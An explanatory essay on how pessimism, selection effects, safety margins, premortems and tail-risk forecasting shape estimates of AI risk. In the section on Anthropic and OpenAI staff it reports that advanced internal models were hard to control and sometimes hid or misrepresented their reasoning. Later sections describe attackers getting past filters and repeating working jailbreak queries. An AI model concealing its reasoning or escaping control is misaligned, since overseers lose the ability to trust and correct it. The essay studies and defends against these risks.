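On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that people should therefore help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival, so doubling the odds earned one point.

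The advice was partly about morale. Yudkowsky thought it was hard to stay motivated when even doubling humanity's chances of survival would leave them at 0 percent after rounding, so he suggested a goal that people could still make progress towards. He did not tell them to stop working, and he warned them against desperate or unethical schemes. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, but his answer left many readers sure that the post was serious.

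One of the most popular replies said that trying to help humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds. The essay that compared the situation to a losing game of *Magic* suggested looking for ways to win instead. Both replies and the post itself made claims about what keeps people working, but nobody measured how the post affected its readers' work. It probably encouraged some and discouraged others, as imagining failure did with the dart throwers.

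Yudkowsky's advice also differs from defensive pessimism, in which an anxious student keeps her goal of passing and imagines particular mishaps that she can do something about. Yudkowsky advised his readers to keep their forecast and change their goal. That might relieve someone who feels personally responsible for saving the world, but it doesn't give her a list of things to fix.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

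No one has run a large experiment on how bleak messages affect people who work on AI safety. The nearest substitute is research on climate change. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues published a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries that tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, including a text that presented its effects in a "doom and gloom" style. They measured people's beliefs, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. The task involved searching pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

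The gloomy text increased information sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other approach. But people who read it did less of the tree-planting task than people in the control group. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it. One possible reason is that people who had already spent time on an exercise had less patience for a dull task. The effects on opinions were small. The best approaches raised belief in climate change by 2.3 percent and support for policies by 2.6 percent.

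Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and colleagues later tested 17 other approaches on 31,324 Americans, this time to see which would get people to campaign or give money. The approach that worked most consistently stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels to act. This result is consistent with the idea that people make more effort when they think it will achieve something, although the study did not repeat the earlier test.

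These volunteers read one message and then did a few minutes of dull work, so we can learn little from the results about people who have chosen AI safety as a career. The results are more relevant to how a movement talks to outsiders. If its members judge their messages by how often people share them, they will tend to choose the gloomiest, even if those messages do nothing to get people working.

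### Who joins, who stays and who leaves

A group can become more pessimistic without any of its members changing their minds. For example, the more likely people think a disaster is, the more likely they are to join a new field that works on preventing it.

| Estimated chance of disaster | People who hear about the field | Share who join | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 700 | 1 percent | 7 |
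| 10 percent | 200 | 10 percent | 20 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 40 percent | 40 |

The average estimate is about 8 percent among the 1,000 but 33 percent among the 67 members. If half of the most worried members leave in despair, the members' average falls to 26 percent. If instead the seven least worried members and half of the middle group leave for other work, it rises to 42 percent.

Now a newcomer arrives who would have said 10 percent. She sees that the experts average 33 percent and moves halfway towards them, to about 22 percent. That would be sensible if the average reflected only what the experts knew, but part of it reflects who chose to join. She may then count as one more worried expert, and the next newcomer will defer to her.

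Outsiders still shouldn't ignore the group. People who study volcanoes probably worry about them more than most of us do, and some took up the subject because they had learned something alarming. It is hard to tell how much of the group's average worry comes from knowledge and how much from temperament. Asking what evidence changed members' minds after they joined, and in which direction, is a better test than counting worried experts.

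Surveys add another selection effect, because not everyone replies. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would lose much of its value because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that 44 replied, with a mean answer of about 30 percent and a median of 20 percent. A second question, about the same loss resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, got a mean of about 40 percent and a median of 30 percent. One reader commented that the results were higher than those of similar surveys and suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented. If the 73 people who did not reply would have answered 10 percent on average, the mean for the first question would have been about 18 percent.

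Members may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In a 2024 survey, alignment researchers mostly doubted that alignment research would do much to speed up AI development, but expected their colleagues to be more worried about this than they were (AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The most worried participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made a similar mistake. A newcomer who adjusts her views to fit what she thinks everybody believes may therefore adopt a view that few of them hold.

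### The staff of Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, some of the bleakest views of AI came from inside the companies that build it. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

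Two dozen people can't show what share of the staff agrees, and those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than those who don't. But they know about models that outsiders have never used, so their fears deserve more weight than the same fears from people who have only read about AI.

The employees drew different conclusions from their fears. Some thought the control problem could be solved, while others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would help less if the danger came from the model itself. Mills reports that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that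 keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about whether to stay at an AI company. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). But he thought Anthropic was trying its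 best, and he stayed.

His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. They may know more about the models, or people who find the danger absorbing may stay in the job while those who find it unbearable leave. Money could also affect who stays. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value, but colleagues with more money at stake may find it harder to leave. If the people who most want to stop training keep resigning, those who remain will increasingly favour carrying on, even if nobody has changed their mind.

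## How can a team plan for bad cases without distorting its estimates?

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model, and its safety team has two dangers to deal with. An attacker might use the model to cause a disaster, or a software fault might expose customers' private records. Either would do about $1 billion of harm, and the team has time to work on only one before the release. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

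The team knows the risk of a leak fairly well, because about 1 percent of many similar releases led to one. It has no such record for misuse, so it splits that risk into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Best estimate | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker tries to use the model in its first year | 20 percent | 40 percent |
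| The attacker gets past the filters | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| The model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| All three | 0.1 percent | 2.4 percent |

Each cautious value is two to four times the best estimate, but their product is 24 times the product of the best estimates. If the team reports 2.4 percent, misuse will look more than twice as likely as a leak, although by the best estimates a leak is ten times as likely as misuse. A team relying on the padded figure would therefore work on misuse. If a few weeks of work could halve either risk, that would cut the expected loss by $0.5 million, while working on the leak would cut it by $5 million.

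### The same decision with one visible margin

A better record starts with the best estimate and its range. The 5 percent for the filters might come from a test in which 5 of 100 attacks succeeded. That result alone is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, and real attackers may be more skilled than the testers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, usually without a margin of error. They recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, since it describes one set of prompts.

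The team should not get the top of its range by multiplying the three cautious values. Suppose each best estimate is the median of a lognormal distribution and each cautious value is its 95th percentile. If the three quantities are independent, the 95th percentile of their product is about 0.67 percent, well below the 2.4 percent that multiplying the cautious values gives. The range extends further above 0.1 percent than below it, so the average is about 0.2 percent. The team should compare that average with the 1 percent chance of a leak, and the leak is still five times as likely.

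Next, the team writes down its bad case as something to design for: "Suppose a skilled attacker is already past the filters." The engineers ask whether anyone would notice in time and find that nobody would. They propose a $3 million monitoring tool that they think would stop the attack. They have not had to estimate how likely the attack is, and they leave the bad case out of the table of risks.

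The company uses the estimate again when it decides whether to buy the tool. The expected loss from misuse is 0.2 percent of $1 billion, or $2 million, so by the threshold p > C/H the tool is not quite worth its price. The head of safety thinks the company should lean towards caution because nobody could undo an attack. She counts the harm at double its estimated size, which raises the expected loss to $4 million, and the company buys the tool. With the padded estimate, even a $20 million safeguard would have looked worthwhile.

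| Entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.1 percent in the first year, with an average of 0.2 percent |
| Range | 0.015 to 0.67 percent |
| Bad case for design | A skilled attacker is already past the filters |
| Margin | Count the harm from misuse twice |
| Owner of the margin | The head of safety |
| Review | Three months after release, or at once if someone gets past the filters |

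Three months later, new tests lower the estimate for the filters from 5 to 2 percent. The average risk falls to about 0.08 percent, and the expected loss falls to $1.6 million, even when counted twice. The tool is no longer worth $3 million a year, and anyone who reads the record can see why. If the head of safety still wants to keep it, she has to argue for a larger margin.

Companies already write something like this record when they make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the argument after every round of testing and keeping the old versions in a registry. A registry would make it harder to change a margin unnoticed.

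### The premortem

The record covers only the dangers someone has thought of. One way to find others is a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader then uses it to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, someone who had said little until then pointed out that a program for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

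Everyone on the team knows that the working assumption "the project has failed" may be false. In 1989, the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this kind of assumption by asking some people to explain an event as though it had certainly happened, and others to explain one that might happen. According to *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, those who treated the event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons. Klein's article describes this as a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*, and many writers have repeated the claim, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were good.

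In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence. They gave 178 university students a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned them to one of five conditions, which included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

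Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The experiment could not show whether they were, because nobody carried out the plan. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students lost more confidence in a computer security plan after imagining that it had failed than after imagining that it had succeeded, but that plan's real chance of success was also unknown.

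An experiment published in 2016 gives better evidence about quality. In it, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed, and a panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to *The premortem*, the teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

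Premortems may not lead people to act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. Each team thought of about 18 reasons its project might fail. A common one was that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified their game. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced people's confidence, but also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely than those who didn't to do anything to improve their results.

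The release team can allow for this by giving every reason on its list to someone who can check it. Suppose a member writes, "The filters were not running on one of our products." An engineer can check that within a day. The team should raise its estimate if the claim is true and leave it unchanged if the claim is false, however alarming it sounded in the meeting.

### When a pessimistic correction makes an estimate more accurate

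A team's best estimate is sometimes too optimistic, and the team should then make it more pessimistic. The best-known case is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar ones ran late. In a study published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, and they took 56. In another study, students named a date by which they were 99 percent sure of finishing a project, and only about 45 percent had finished by then.

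The students' worst cases were still too optimistic, probably because they were based on the same expectations about the work as their other estimates. A record of past projects is a better guide. If a student's last five essays each took about 1.6 times as long as she had planned, she can multiply the time she plans for the next one by 1.6. This makes her forecast more accurate without adding a safety margin, since about half of her essays would still finish late.

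The British Treasury makes this kind of correction to the costs of public projects. In 2002 the consultants Mott MacDonald compared the planned and actual costs of 50 large projects, and the Treasury used the results to publish a set of uplifts, percentages that planners add to their estimates. These are the highest ones for building costs:

| Type of project | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24 percent |
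| Standard civil engineering, such as most roads | 44 percent |
| Unusual buildings | 51 percent |
| Unusual civil engineering | 66 percent |
| Equipment and development, such as new software | 200 percent |

Planners start with these uplifts and may reduce them as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. A fixed uplift would penalize a team that had planned carefully.

In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, calculated how much the UK Department for Transport should add to cost estimates, using a method that separates accuracy from caution. Based on past overruns, he suggested adding 40 percent to a railway's estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. If engineers estimate that a line will cost £100 million, adding £40 million corrects for their optimism. Another £17 million provides a safety margin,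 which a minister can choose whether to fund.

A correction like this requires a record of errors that were mostly in one direction. If a safety team's earlier estimates were too low as often as they were too high, raising the next one would make it less accurate on average. An uplift can also become too large over time. Once engineers know that the Treasury will add 44 percent, they may start adding something themselves, and the final estimate then includes the same overrun twice.

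### Reasonable worst-case scenarios

For emergencies, British officials plan around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst version of an event that they consider plausible enough to prepare for. In July 2009, as swine flu spread, the government's chief medical adviser, Liam Donaldson, told the health service to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths. The planners had assumed that 30 percent of the population would fall ill and that up to 0.35 percent of those people would die:

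62 million × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000.

Officials lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. An independent review by Deirdre Hine later put deaths at 457, so the first figure, if read as a forecast, was more than 140 times too high.

The figure of 65,000 deaths was more defensible as a plan than as a prediction. Early in an epidemic, doctors mostly see people who are seriously ill. If they see only one case in ten, the death rate among known cases is about ten times the true rate. Officials could not yet tell how many mild cases they were missing, and hospitals that had prepared for 500 deaths could not have coped with 65,000. Officials also kept revising the figure as evidence came in. But many people saw it in headlines, where it looked like a prediction, and some later cited it as proof that the government had panicked.

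The scenarios failed more seriously before Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the government for relying too much on a single scenario, pandemic flu. That scenario was very pessimistic and allowed for hundreds of thousands of deaths. But the planners assumed the virus would spread widely, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and paid little attention to stopping the spread. A separate scenario for a new infectious disease allowed for at most a few hundred deaths, whereas Covid-19 had contributed to more than 230,000 deaths in the UK by the end of 2023.

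Planning for the best-informed enemy works for a cipher because every other enemy is a weaker version of that one. Britain's gloomy flu plan gave little protection against Covid-19 because Covid-19 was not a weaker version of flu. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for flu, which do nothing against a coronavirus, and it had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale. Planning for a flu twice as deadly would not have exposed either gap. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and considering how to prevent the harm in each, as well as how to live with it.

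The release team makes the same mistake if its only bad case is a skilled attacker. It should also suppose that the filters are off, as some of Anthropic's were for eleven months, or that the model does harm without anyone asking it to. A monitoring tool built to flag suspicious customers might miss both.

### Extrapolating from small tests

A team can estimate some rare bad cases instead of assuming them. A company might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, 2025) describes a way to forecast the worst results of a large release from a small test.

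A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that is refused once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it for each test query, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Even if no query gets a harmful answer during a test, these estimates can show how close some queries came to getting one.

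They then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and look at the ten highest. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.03 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1.8 percent. The negative natural log of p has halved from about 8 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

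| Number of queries | −log p for the worst one | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03 percent |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8 percent |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14 percent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37 percent |

The team has never seen a query that works more than one time in fifty, but it can expect to see one that works more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a wider set of tests, some starting from only 100 queries, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve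 to all the scores. The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gained it power, in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

If a forecast is only accurate to within a factor of ten, 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, and a team that uses the method should record that range beside the figure. The largest releases in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so nobody has checked whether the line holds for billions of queries.

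The method assumes that queries after release will come from the same source as the ones in the test, and a deliberate attacker breaks that assumption. He learns from each refusal, and once he finds a query that works 37 percent of the time, sending it three times gives him a 75 percent chance of success. He can then share the query with others. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. The release team can therefore replace guesswork about ordinary use with the forecast, but the engineers should still design on the assumption that a skilled attacker is already past the filters.

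### Newer methods in 2026

The forecast can fail even without a clever attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word when given real users' messages that had been marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause of such errors is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test but common enough to turn up after release. If these queries behave quite differently from ordinary ones, a line fitted to the ordinary ones cannot reveal them.

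Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it so that its worst results would fall closer to the forecast line, while discouraging it from becoming riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. They have shown this only in small experiments, with models far less capable than the leading ones.

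Another approach measures the rare event with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it often gives harmful answers, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers in 100 of 500 tries, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The estimate for the real model is then 20 percent divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Asking the real model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers. In the paper, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

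Angell and colleagues also showed how much a quick test can miss. When they asked the model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 tries at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question is weak evidence about the risk from similar ones.

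The altered copy requires access to the inside of the model, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers send the model artificial prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme results, make variations on those and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach results that about one original prompt in 1,000 would produce. They measured wasteful behaviour, such as endless answers, in 12 models, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models, but they apply to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

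OpenAI estimates those rates more directly by replaying old conversations. It removes the old model's last answer from each conversation and has the new model write another, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared them with what happened after the release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92 percent of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were wrong by roughly ten times as much.

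A company that keeps doing this will build up a record like the Treasury's for roads, and can then see whether its estimates lean towards optimism. The record will cover only fairly common behaviour, because the method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 5,000 times a day. OpenAI therefore still runs separate tests for rare dangers and deliberate attacks.
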